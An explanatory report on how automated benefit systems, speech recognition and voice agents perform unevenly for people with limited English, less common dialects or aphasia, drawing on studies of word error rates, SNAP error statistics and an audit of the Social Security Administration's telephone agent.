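# Uneven performance of automated benefit systems for non-English speakers and vulnerable people

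## How benefit agencies use automated systems and how errors are counted

Benefit agencies in the United States use automated systems to answer callers, explain rules, read documents, translate letters and help decide who gets food, health care or income support. The older systems apply rules that programmers wrote. Many newer ones rely on speech recognition, which turns speech into text, or on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce answers, translations or classifications. These systems tend to make more mistakes with people who speak a language other than English or a less common dialect, and with people whose disability affects their speech, and some of these people depend heavily on the benefits.

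Use of the newer tools varies a good deal by state. Code for America, a non-profit that works on government technology, found in its *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) that nearly every state had started an AI pilot, often a tool that helps employees with research and summaries. Only a small group of states had built AI into the work of several agencies. Many others used it mainly for fraud detection, document processing or customer chat. States were weakest at measuring the tools' results, so an agency may use one for some time without knowing which people it fails.

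Much of this activity concerns three safety-net programmes, which are public schemes that help people in need with food, health care or income. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which many people still call food stamps, gives low-income households money for groceries on a payment card. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts its reach at 41 million people. Medicaid is health insurance for people with low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund together. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's wages for a limited time after a job loss, and claimants must usually report every week or two whether they have worked. Each state runs all three programmes from day to day, with its own phone lines, forms and computer systems.

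### One claim, from first question to appeal

A hotel cleaner who speaks Vietnamese at home and gets by in English at work might look into SNAP after her hours fall. She first has to find out that the programme exists and that she may qualify. Many people don't get past this step. Jo and colleagues cite research from 2004 in which about half of those eligible for SNAP believed they were not. A chatbot on the agency's website may answer her questions; some states are rolling out such chatbots for Medicaid, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. If she phones, she may reach a voice agent, an automated telephone system that recognises speech, works out the request and replies aloud. Ordinary phone menus can also be a barrier. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), found that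 Florida's SNAP website advertised help in 17 languages through a single phone number, but the opening menu at that number offered only English, Spanish and Creole.

She then fills in an application, possibly one that software has translated. Software may also handle the form once it arrives. Michigan uses AI to process SNAP applications (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, Daily Press, 2026), and New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini model to streamline the start of an unemployment claim. Next, she submits proof of identity, address and income, such as pay stubs and a lease. Document-reading software can pull names and amounts off the scans, and a matching program can compare them with wage records. According to Axios, someone who reports slightly different incomes on two aid applications can lose a benefit they qualify for.

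Under the rules in USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *State SNAP Interview Toolkit* (2023), a state cannot approve a SNAP application before an interview or deny one without offering an interview, and the people who interview applicants and determine eligibility must be state civil servants. The interviewer may find that an applicant qualifies even though a literacy or language barrier made them look ineligible on the form. Automation can still make it harder to reach an interviewer. According to Tennessee Department of Human Services' *What To Expect After Applying for SNAP*, most interviews there take place by phone, and an applicant who misses the call can ring a contact centre to complete or rebook the interview. If a voice agent answers at such a centre, it has to understand the caller before they can speak to a person.

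At the decision stage, rules software calculates eligibility and the monthly amount from household size, income and deductions. A scoring model may also estimate the chance of fraud and send the case for extra checks. States differ in how much of the decision they want to automate. Florida's lawmakers put an AI check of SNAP eligibility into the state's 2027 budget, while in Missouri only caseworkers make the final determination (AI Magazine, 2026).

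The agency then sends a written notice, often from a template that software fills in and sometimes translates. If the cleaner is approved, she will repeat much of the process at renewal, since states must interview most SNAP households at least once every 12 months. Software may recheck her income against databases and send the renewal form. If she is denied, the notice must give the reason, and she has a right to an appeal hearing, as NCOA's *How to Apply for SNAP in Your State* explains. She can use that right only if she understands the letter. A lawyer told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights about a client who received a denial letter in English from the Social Security Administration. The client struggled with the letter even with a relative's help, did not learn that she could appeal, and missed the deadline.

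### Procedural denial

A claimant can lose a benefit over a missed form, deadline or interview without anyone finding her ineligible. This is called a procedural denial. Under SNAP's rules, for example, if an applicant misses her interview, the state must send her a Notice of Missed Interview, which makes her responsible for rescheduling. If she contacts the state within 30 days of applying, it must offer her a second interview. If she does not, it sends a denial on day 30, even if her income is well under the limit.

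A language barrier can directly cause people to lose benefits. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights cites a study of Medicaid renewals in Illinois in which members who spoke limited English were over five times as likely as other members to lose their coverage. Of those with limited English, 99% said their renewal notice had come in English and 85% said they needed help reading it. The study does not prove that the English notices caused the whole gap, because people with limited English often face other obstacles, and the Commission acknowledges that these are hard to separate.

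Official statistics measure only part of the problem. The U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, publishes a case and procedural error rate, which is the share of denials, terminations and suspensions in which the state made at least one mistake. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* puts the national rate at 44.5% for fiscal year 2023. The decision was wrong in 17% of the cases. Most of the other errors involved the notice, the procedure or the timing. 18% of notices were inaccurate and 15% were not specific, clear or understandable, and some had both problems. The national rate was similar in 2024, at 43.81%, but USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* lists rates of 18.40% in Idaho and 82.30% in Georgia.

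FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, treats these figures as the share of eligible people whom states wrongfully denied or cut off. This overstates wrongful denials and cut-offs, since a correct refusal with a faulty letter also counts as an error. But FRAC also points out that the figures miss some applicants. When an applicant cannot reach a caseworker for the interview, the state records a proper denial for "failure to complete interview" and does not count it as an error. A phone system that could not understand callers might therefore cause people to lose benefits without raising the official error rate.

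### Who is at risk

Limited English proficiency (LEP) is the official US term for speaking English less than "very well". The Census Bureau asks people who speak another language at home how well they speak English, and anyone who answers "well", "not well" or "not at all" has LEP. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights puts the number at 27.6 million people in 2023, or 8.7% of the population over the age of five. For 2024, Migration Policy Institute's *Frequently Requested Statistics on Immigrants and Immigration in the United States* gives 28.9 million, and the 2025 survey results in USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* imply about 27.4 million. Spanish speakers made up 64% of the group in 2023. LEP was much more common among people who spoke Vietnamese (57%) or Chinese (52%) at home than among those who spoke German (14%).

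Some evidence supports counting people who speak English "well" as having limited English. In a 2003 national literacy assessment, people who rated their English "very well" scored on average in the same band as people who spoke only English, while those who answered "well" scored a band lower. Reading an eligibility notice requires more skill in English than chatting with a neighbour.

People with limited English proficiency (LEP) are more likely than fluent speakers to need safety-net programmes and less likely to enrol. The Commission cites estimates from 2019 that, among people eligible for California's version of SNAP, about 93% of English speakers were enrolled, compared with 58% of Spanish speakers, 33% of Cantonese speakers and 16% of Mandarin speakers.

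The LEP figure leaves out many others whom automated systems may serve badly. The census asks people how well they speak English only if they speak another language at home, so the 27.6 million does not include lifelong speakers of less common English dialects, or native speakers who stutter or have slurred speech after a stroke. People with cognitive disabilities, some older people and people with little schooling may hear or read every word correctly and still get lost in a long menu or give an answer that does not fit the options. Many claimants belong to more than one of these groups.

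### Why agencies automate

Agencies have serious reasons for using these tools. *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024), from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, describes chronic shortages of capacity and urgent pressure to process cases quickly and pay the right amounts. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, attributes SNAP payment errors to outdated technology, staff shortages, incomplete files and layered rules. Stricter work requirements and more frequent renewals in SNAP and Medicaid will add to the workload in 2027. Automation is already saving some agencies time. A Missouri official told AI Magazine (2026) that automated document intake saves close to 600 hours a month on paper SNAP applications, about the working time of four employees.

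The argument for automation is perhaps strongest for language. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data on Detailed Languages Spoken at Home* (2025) covers more than 500 languages and language groups, and no benefit office can keep interpreters for all of them. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that interpreters for less common languages are scarce, although it also criticised overreliance on machine translation. A chatbot or voice agent can offer dozens of languages at midnight without a wait. The existing service also sets a low standard, since states made some mistake in 44.5% of SNAP denials and cut-offs in 2023. An automated line that answered at once and understood the caller would probably prevent some missed interviews.

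### Counting the errors

Accuracy is the share of decisions that a system gets right, but it does not show which kind of mistake the system makes. In an eligibility decision, a false positive approves someone who does not qualify, which costs public money. A false negative refuses someone who does qualify, which can leave a household without food or medicine. For a fraud score, "positive" means a flag for suspected fraud, so a false positive puts an honest claimant under suspicion and a false negative misses a fraudulent claim.

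SNAP's best-known statistic, the payment error rate, counts benefits that states paid in the wrong amount, including payments to households that did not qualify, but not wrongful denials. FRAC points out that a state that denied every application would have an error rate of zero. USDA (2026) put the rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, and states at or above 6% will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases as soon as October 2027. An agency that tunes its software to lower the rate therefore has a financial reason to prefer wrongful denials to wrongful payments.

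Averages can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 1,000 eligible households apply, of which 900 are fluent in English and 100 have LEP, which is close to the national proportion. The system wrongly refuses 18 of the fluent households (2%) and 20 of the households with LEP (20%). With 38 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the agency can truthfully report 96.2% accuracy, even though a household with LEP is ten times as likely to be wrongly refused. Only results by group, meaning separate figures for each language, dialect or disability, would show this difference.

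For speech recognition the standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A tester compares the software's transcript with what the speaker really said and counts the words that the software replaced, left out or added:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If a man claiming unemployment insurance says "I did not work last week" and the software writes "I did work last week", it has reversed his answer by deleting one word out of six, for a word error rate (WER) of about 17%. If it had written "I didn't work last week", it would have made one substitution and one deletion, for a WER of 33%, unless the tester expanded contractions before scoring. The formula gives every word the same weight, so the harmless transcript scores twice as badly as the one that could stop his payment.

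## Speech recognition across accents, dialects and speech disabilities

The best-known evidence that speech recognition works worse for some Americans than for others dates from 2020. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, chosen so that speaker age, gender and clip length were similar. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers.

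These averages understate how often a transcript was useless. Callers can often recover when a system gets one word wrong, but not when it turns their answer into nonsense. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript unusable, the systems failed on 23% of clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of clips from white speakers.

### Tracing the gap to pronunciation

Speech recognition systems of that period generally combined an acoustic model, which matched sounds to possible words, with a language model, which estimated which words were likely to come next. Koenecke and colleagues examined both models to find the source of the fault.

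The researchers first ruled out unusual vocabulary as the cause of the gap, since at least 98% of the words that each group used were in the systems' vocabularies. They could not test the companies' language models, so they used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable next words a model has to choose from, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers, which suggests that the Black speakers' words should, if anything, have been easier to transcribe.

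The remaining possible cause was how the speakers sounded. The researchers found 206 cases in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said the same short phrase, such as "and my mother was a". WER was still about twice as high for the Black speakers. The researchers concluded that the systems handled the pronunciation, rhythm and pitch of African American Vernacular English badly. The companies had probably trained their systems on too little of this dialect, which has its own regular sounds and grammar. The results by town are consistent with this. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few features of the dialect, their median WER was 20%, close to that of the white speakers. In Princeville, North Carolina, where they used the most, it was 38%.

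One doubt remained. All the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California, and the Princeville interviews came from 2004 cassette tapes. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, removed most of these differences. They used good recordings of 16 native English speakers from Washington State, four from each of four ethnic groups, who all read the same words in the sentence "write ___ today". Their tests of four commercial systems, which date from 2022, gave these word error rates:

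| Speakers | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama (Native American) | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Mexican American | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The gap between Black and white speakers persisted, but it was smaller than in 2020. IBM's WER was the same for both groups, so Scott and colleagues overstate the result when they call the gaps consistent across systems. Each group also had only four people, so one unusual speaker could change a whole row of the table. The table is perhaps most useful for its other two groups, the Mexican American and Yakama speakers. They had grown up speaking English, yet every system made more errors with them than with the white speakers.

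### Has the gap closed?

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2020. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether the gaps between accents had also shrunk. They tested 16 systems, released between October 2021 and November 2025 by developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used in their own published tests. For each set, they measured the gap in WER between the accent with the highest average WER and a standard accent, which was mainstream US English in seven sets and southern British English in the eighth.

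The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US speakers who read from *The Little Prince*. The gap declined significantly over the four years in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the system that did best with Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which compared accents within the British Isles, the last few releases widened the gap back to its four-year average.

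Performance was fairly steady across systems for mainstream US English but could drop sharply from one system to another for other accents. The most extreme case involved MMS, a model Meta released in 2023 to cover more than 1,000 languages. On one set of English sentences, its word error rate (WER) for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than that of an earlier version of Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recognition model.

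Metzger and colleagues attribute this to how developers test new systems on benchmarks, which are shared collections of test recordings. The technical reports for these systems describe 61 evaluations, and only 12 took any account of accent. Mainstream US English was always included. Developers will therefore find out before release if a new model gets worse at US English, but may never learn that it got worse at Nkore-accented English. Some benchmarks contain many accents, but a single average over the whole collection hides poor results on the rarer ones. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen topped a public leaderboard with a WER of about 5%, but its error rate nearly doubled for speakers with Cantonese and Nkore accents. The explanation is plausible but circumstantial, since the paper does not show that developers who tested more accents built systems with smaller gaps.

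The study has other limits. In seven of the eight sets, people read aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation. Most of the accents are from people who learned English as a second language, and African American English is missing, so the results do not directly update those from 2020. The 16 systems include commercial products, research models and models built mainly for something other than accurate English transcription, so a later release was not always meant to be more accurate. Choosing the worst accent in each set also gives a larger gap than most speakers would face, and with only 16 systems, a modest decline in that gap could easily miss statistical significance. The results don't rule out progress, but they give an agency good reason not to assume that the newest system, or the one at the top of a leaderboard, will work for its callers.

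### Spanish, Hindi and Urdu

In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) report some of the most recent figures for languages other than English. In October and early November 2026 they tested eleven live transcription systems, including products from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Zoom, on 20 short clips from each of eleven languages and dialects.

The systems recognized Spanish well. The test included speakers from Latin America, Spain and Puerto Rico, and most systems had a WER below 10% on the European languages. Many of these clips came from people reading aloud or speaking in a parliament, which is probably easier to recognize than a phone call about lost wages. Still, Spanish speakers make up nearly two-thirds of people with limited English proficiency (LEP), and for many of them, recognizing clear, unmixed Spanish may no longer be the main obstacle.

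The WER for Hindi varied widely by product, from 2.6% on the best system to 34.6% on the worst. The range for Urdu was even wider, from 12.3% to above 85%, because some systems wrote it in the wrong script. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are very similar, but Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. Several systems wrote most of the Urdu clips in Devanagari, one of them even when the researchers had selected Urdu, and Zoom's wrote 19 of the 20 in Latin letters. WER counts a word in the wrong script as an error even if the system recognised it correctly. In a benefit office, a language model might cope with such a transcript, but a caseworker who reads only Urdu and English could not read the Devanagari.

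Every system performed poorly on everyday Arabic. Word error rates on speech from the United Arab Emirates ranged from 48.8% to 61.8%, though some of these errors may be spelling differences, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling.

Some languages are missing from such comparisons. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that speakers of Haitian Creole, Igbo or Wolof may find that a system does not support their language. WER cannot be calculated without a transcript, so a vendor's table of error rates can leave out the callers its system serves worst.

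### Speakers with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder that follows brain damage, often from a stroke. Some people with aphasia speak in short, halting phrases, and others speak fluently but with wrong words or sounds. Many also have trouble writing and typing, so an online form may be no easier for them than a phone call.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial services on interviews with 321 people who had aphasia and 216 who did not. All six had higher word error rates for speakers with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The most accurate service, Rev AI, had a rate of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the others. The least accurate, Microsoft's, had rates of 17% and 9%.

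WER varied widely among people with aphasia. It was 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, compared with 7% for people without the condition. It was 11.7% for the mildest type in the sample and 30.5% for the most severe, although only 12 people had the latter. OpenAI's Whisper ranked third of six services for the mildest type but last for the most severe, so an agency that chose a service by its average WER could end up with a poor one for callers with the most severe aphasia.

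Testers scoring a transcript have to decide whether it should keep false starts, as in "he he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia, and all of them preferred the cleanest version, "he wanted to, they were having a ball". The choice changed the average word error rate (WER) by no more than two points, but that was enough to reverse the ranking of Amazon's and OpenAI's systems.

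Mei and colleagues collected their transcripts in October 2023. The services have changed since, so the exact figures are out of date and the ranking may be too. The differences by type of aphasia are a better guide to what a new test should look for.

### How the errors arise

A speech recognition system can lose a caller's words before it tries to recognize them. Many systems first use a voice activity detector to decide which stretches of audio contain speech. If the detector classes a quiet voice as silence, it may discard the words. When Mansoor and colleagues put such a detector in front of Whisper and let it drop audio, the word error rate for whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. This result is for whispered speech, but people whose disability gives them a weak or breathy voice might lose words in the same way.

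Mei and colleagues had to avoid Microsoft's default setting because it stopped transcribing during the long pauses common in aphasia. A phone line that kept the default could cut a caller off in the middle of an answer. When a distant microphone recorded several people talking, the systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested had word error rates of 38.7% to 94.9%. Background talk may affect poorer people more often, since Mei and colleagues cite research that links louder surroundings to lower socioeconomic status.

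An agency can set the transcription language in advance or let the software detect it, but either approach can fail when a caller uses two languages. Mansoor and colleagues tested this with recordings that joined clips in English to clips in another language. With only English selected, Google's Gemini, Deepgram's speech recognition system and a copy of Whisper that the researchers ran themselves lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of recordings, meaning that fewer than a fifth of its words were transcribed. Selecting both languages cut the losses to between 33% and 46%. Meta's system and two from OpenAI lost the non-English part in at most 20% of recordings even on the English-only setting, so the failure rate depends partly on which product an agency buys and how it sets it up.

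These recordings were artificial, with a different speaker and a short pause at each change of language. Bilingual people often switch mid-sentence without pausing. A system set to English may get the date wrong if a woman says "I lost my job en marzo", but the test does not measure how often that would happen.

The system must then match sounds to words. Many newer systems do this with a single neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts, instead of separate acoustic and language models. The network learns the pronunciations common in its training data. Some Americans pronounce "caught" and "cot" alike. Scott and colleagues found cases where systems wrote "cot" when a speaker who distinguishes the two words said "caught", and "neck" when a speaker dropped the last sound of "next". They suggest that the training recordings came mostly from people who merge the two vowels.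 This is probably part of the explanation, but their counts are very small. For Apple's system, the three pronunciation features they tabulate coincided with only 13 of the 1,854 errors for African American speakers.

More data does not necessarily solve this. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings, but a collection that large can still contain very little speech in a particular accent.

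When the sound is unclear, the system relies more on its prediction of which words usually go together, which can lead to errors with dialect grammar. Speakers of African American English can leave out forms of "be", as in "he a pastor". GPT-2's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, was 305 for that phrase and 67 for "he's a pastor". The dialect also uses "be" for habits, so "I be working Saturdays" means that the speaker regularly works on Saturdays. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) cites research in which systems failed to recognise this use. When a claimant reports her hours, such an error could remove the information that she works them regularly. Grammar seems to matter less than sound, however. In a sample of the 2020 recordings, clips from Black speakers averaged 3.5 pronunciation features of the dialect and 0.5 grammatical ones.

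Whisper also sometimes predicts text during pauses, producing fluent passages that have no basis in the audio. Mei and colleagues quote a case from earlier research in which a speaker described falling ill with "viral something", and Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". When they checked transcripts by hand themselves, they found 56 clips with invented text, 53 of them from people with aphasia. These made up about 1.2% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 0.2% of the others. Both figures are minimums because the researchers checked only some of the transcripts. They found no invented text from the other five services.

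Silence is the likely trigger. Whisper was more likely to invent text for clips with a larger share of silence, even after the researchers controlled for aphasia. When they edited some clips, for example by adding seconds of silence, Whisper invented text for 85 clips from people with aphasia and 65 from people without it. The problem can therefore affect anyone who pauses long enough, such as a caller who puts the phone down to look for a pay stub. An invented sentence about income could do more damage than a missing one, because nothing in the transcript marks it as false.

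### Names, numbers and the word "not"

The answers that matter most on a benefits call are often short, such as a surname, a street, a date, a sum, or a yes or no. Word error rate (WER) is least informative for these answers. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. They ran the recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft and accepted any spelling that sounded right. On average, the models got the street wrong 44% of the time.

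That average includes some very small versions of Whisper that a large agency would be unlikely to choose. The largest version did better, but it still got 27% of the street names wrong, even though its overall WER was 14%. Easy words like "I'm on" lower the WER but don't help identify the street.

The models named the street correctly 64% of the time for people whose only main language was English, and 46% of the time for people with a different main language. Only 19 of the 78 participants named English alone, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Everyone in the study could speak and read English, so callers who know little English might well fare worse. When the researchers looked up one model's transcribed streets on a map, they were on average 1.26 miles from the right place for people who named English alone and 2.4 miles for the others.

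Specifying that the speech would contain an address made almost no difference to the models' accuracy. Giving them the complete list of 29 streets raised average accuracy to only 76%, because they still confused similar-sounding names. In a benefits case, a wrong street name could send an interview notice to the wrong home, and the agency might then deny the claim because the applicant never replied.

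Names make up so little of ordinary speech that errors in them barely affect a system's overall word error rate (WER). In the English dictation that Mansoor and colleagues recorded, 183 of 10,776 words belonged to names. Deepgram's system wrote 81.4% of those words correctly, compared with 91.1% of other words, and the difference added only about 0.2 percentage points to its WER. All the dictation came from one speaker, so the figures are weak evidence about names in general, but errors in names would have a similarly small effect on WER in any long recording.

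The error score doesn't measure how much each error would harm a claimant. Under the strict scoring that Mansoor and colleagues used, writing "seven" instead of "7" counts as an error, though it would do no harm. Writing "fifty" for "fifteen" also counts as one error, but it could more than triple someone's reported income.

Errors in transcribing negations, such as the "not" in "I did not work last week", are dangerous because the wrong version usually still makes sense. The blog post *Your Voice Agent Trusts Every Transcription Error as Fact* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of "can" and "can't" in a sentence about making a payment. Both versions are fluent English, so a program that looks for garbled sentences will not catch the mistake.

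### Narrowing the gaps

Speakers currently do much of the adapting. Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson who spoke less common varieties of English and regularly used voice technology. Most said they constantly had to adjust to make it work, for example by over-pronouncing words or switching to more standard English. Many blamed themselves for the failures even though they knew the systems were not designed for them. The participants were mostly young (the average age at each site was between 23 and 34), and older claimants might find the adjustment harder. Liang and Wassink also cite a finding that about 76% of people who found voice assistants too much effort never used one again, and giving up on a benefits line could have much more serious consequences.

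Developers can shift some of this work back to the software with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of chosen examples. Zhou and colleagues did this without recruiting new speakers. They took public recordings of people speaking languages such as Spanish, used speech software to copy each voice, and generated sentences in that language with an American street name in the middle. They then extracted the street names and trained the model on those clips. Training on fewer than 1,000 clips produced a relative improvement in accuracy of nearly 60% for people whose main language was not English, which would raise an accuracy of 40%, for instance, to about 64%. *AfriNames* (2023) had earlier reported a significant improvement on African names after fine-tuning on accented speech that contained them.

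This looks cheap enough that a state agency could ask a vendor to do it, at least for the streets and towns in its area, which the agency can list in advance. Callers' surnames would be harder to cover, and neither result shows that the same method works for whole conversations. The improvement also may not last. Metzger and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees developers will carry such fixes into their next model.

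Some current systems transcribe whispered speech almost as accurately as normal speech. Mansoor and colleagues used recordings of 107 people who read the same passage in a normal voice and in a whisper. WER changed by less than one point for Gemini, ElevenLabs, Meta's system and two from OpenAI, but rose by 24 points for Zoom's. The passage is well known, which probably made the task easier, but the contrast suggests that the technology can avoid a gap as large as Zoom's. The 2020 recordings and the 2023 transcripts do not show whether the same systems do as well with African American English or aphasia, because both tests predate them.

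## The Social Security Administration's telephone agent

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to about 75 million people in the United States, including retired workers, people with disabilities and the families of workers who have died. It also runs Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a programme for older, blind or disabled people with little income. Since April 2025 a voice agent has answered calls to the agency's national 800 number. Many of these callers are old or ill, and some have the speech difficulties that transcription software handles worst.

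### What the agent does and how to reach a person

The agent greets callers with "How can I help you today?", according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. It gives prepared answers to 74 common questions. The automated system can also confirm what benefits someone receives, check a claim, send out forms and replace a Medicare card, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Delivers Faster Service to More People* (2025) also lists changes of address.

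To speak to an employee, a caller says "agent" during business hours. If the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers a callback. John McGing, a former SSA employee, called on his son's behalf to ask about avoiding overpayments. He told KFF Health News, for its article *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, that the automated agent repeated stock answers whatever he said, that pressing keys did nothing, and that he reached a person only after it "glitched". A legal-aid lawyer told AARP that the automated agent had disconnected some clients because it treated their questions as answered.

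The previous administration had tested a phone agent but not released it. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the agency's chief information officer, told KFF Health News that her team wanted to clean up the policy information behind the answers first. The agency did not reply to KFF's questions.

People who phone a local office may now be served by automation instead of an employee, because the Social Security Administration moved all 1,231 field offices onto its helpline's phone platform in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). According to a table the agency sent to Senator Susan Collins, automation served 5.7 million field-office callers from October 2025 to April 2026, up from 1.4 million in the same months a year earlier. Employees served 11.8 million, down from 15.3 million.

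It is unclear which languages the agent understands. Neither the Inspector General's audit nor the Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* lists them. In late 2025 a spokesperson told AARP that the agency would "expand language support" but did not name any languages. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the agency's leadership, told KFF Health News that the agent made phone help "near impossible" for anyone who needed a translator or a sign language interpreter, but the article gives no figures to support this.

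### How a voice agent handles a call

Many voice agents are a chain of three programs: speech recognition, a language model that reads the transcript and decides what to do, and software that reads the reply aloud. A newer design, called speech-to-speech, replaces the chain with one model that takes in and produces audio. The audit does not specify which design the SSA uses.

Suppose a woman who receives SSI phones for a letter confirming her benefit, which she needs as proof of income for SNAP. The software first has to detect when she has stopped talking, and it may reply too soon if she pauses to find a word. It then has to transcribe her request. If it transcribes "SSI" as "SSDI", the usual abbreviation for Social Security's disability insurance, every later step may concern the wrong programme.

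The agent has to match a caller's words to a request it can handle. Prepared answers reduce the risk that it will state a rule that does not exist, but it can still give a correct answer to a question the caller did not ask. When one client of Community Legal Services of Philadelphia phoned to find out whether the SSA had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, the agent replied with information about railroad retirement and domestic partnerships. In about 25 test calls by AARP, the agent failed on some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and sometimes confused SSI with retirement benefits. AARP acknowledges that its test was unscientific. The Philadelphia group's lawyer, Kristen Dama, said the agent had improved dramatically since its launch.

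Before an agent opens a caller's record, it has to check the caller's identity, typically by matching details such as a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number. Small differences in transcription accuracy grow because the Social Security number has nine digits. If software transcribes each digit correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole number right 91% of the time. At 97% per digit, that falls to 76%. Callers who can type the number on a keypad avoid this problem.

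Once the check succeeds, the agent looks up the record or orders the letter, then speaks its reply. It can introduce a new error here by misreading a date or an amount. A caller who hears a wrong reference number cannot tell that it is wrong.

### Voice agents in controlled tests

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on whole conversations. The researchers, who work at the software company ServiceNow, built a simulated caller that spoke to each agent and pursued a set goal, such as rebooking a flight. The 213 scenarios covered airline customer service, human resources in health care, and IT support, and each agent attempted every scenario five times.

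To be scored as accurate, an agent had to make exactly the right changes to a database, follow the organisation's policies reasonably well and pronounce details such as codes and amounts correctly. The best agent passed in 50% of its conversations. It passed at least once in 81% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five attempts at a scenario averaged 22%. A caller who makes the same request twice could therefore get a correct result one time and a wrong one the other.

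The researchers then gave the simulated caller a French accent, added coffee-shop noise, or did both, using 90 of the scenarios. For agents built as a chain of programs, the accent lowered the share of completed tasks by 10 percentage points on average, and by 17 points for the worst agent. Noise alone also lowered it by 10 points, and the accent and noise together lowered it by 19. The accent did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the three speech-to-speech agents, and the accent and noise together lowered their average task completion by no more than 5 points.

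This suggests that an agency could shrink an accent gap by choosing a different design, though the agent might then break policy more often. The share of conversations in which agents broke the organisation's policies was about 25 percentage points higher on average for speech-to-speech agents. Bogavelli and colleagues warn that this comparison may be unfair, because an agent that fails early in a conversation has fewer chances to break a rule.

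Like the speech recognition models that Zhou and colleagues tested on street names, the chained agents had trouble transcribing specific details, in their case names, dates and codes. Agents that correctly transcribed less than 70% of these details completed 37% of their tasks, compared with 60% for the others. The correlation between transcription accuracy and task completion was 0.93. This does not prove that transcription errors caused the failures, because there were only seven chained agents and they also used different language models. But identity checks depend on these details. Many of the chained agents also often failed to respond when the caller said something very short or spelled a word out, as callers do when they answer "no" or spell a surname.

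The SSA's agent was not among the 12. Rebooking a flight is also harder than choosing one of 74 answers, and developers have released better models since, so the pass rates are a poor guide to how often the SSA's agent succeeds. The accent results are more relevant, although the researchers tested only one accent and no speech disabilities.

### The Inspector General's audit

In July 2025 Senator Warren asked the SSA's Inspector General to audit the agency's waiting times. The Inspector General reported in December that the published figures were accurate and that phone service had improved. The audit also shows that the main figure is a poor measure of how long it takes to reach a person.

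That figure, the "average speed of answer", measures the time callers spend on hold before an employee answers. If a caller accepts the first offer of a callback, the agency records a wait of zero. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* puts the average speed of answer for fiscal year 2025 at 15.9 minutes. Callers who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited 1 hour 51 minutes. The audit's annual figures are slightly lower, at 15 minutes for the speed of answer and 1 hour 49 minutes for callbacks.

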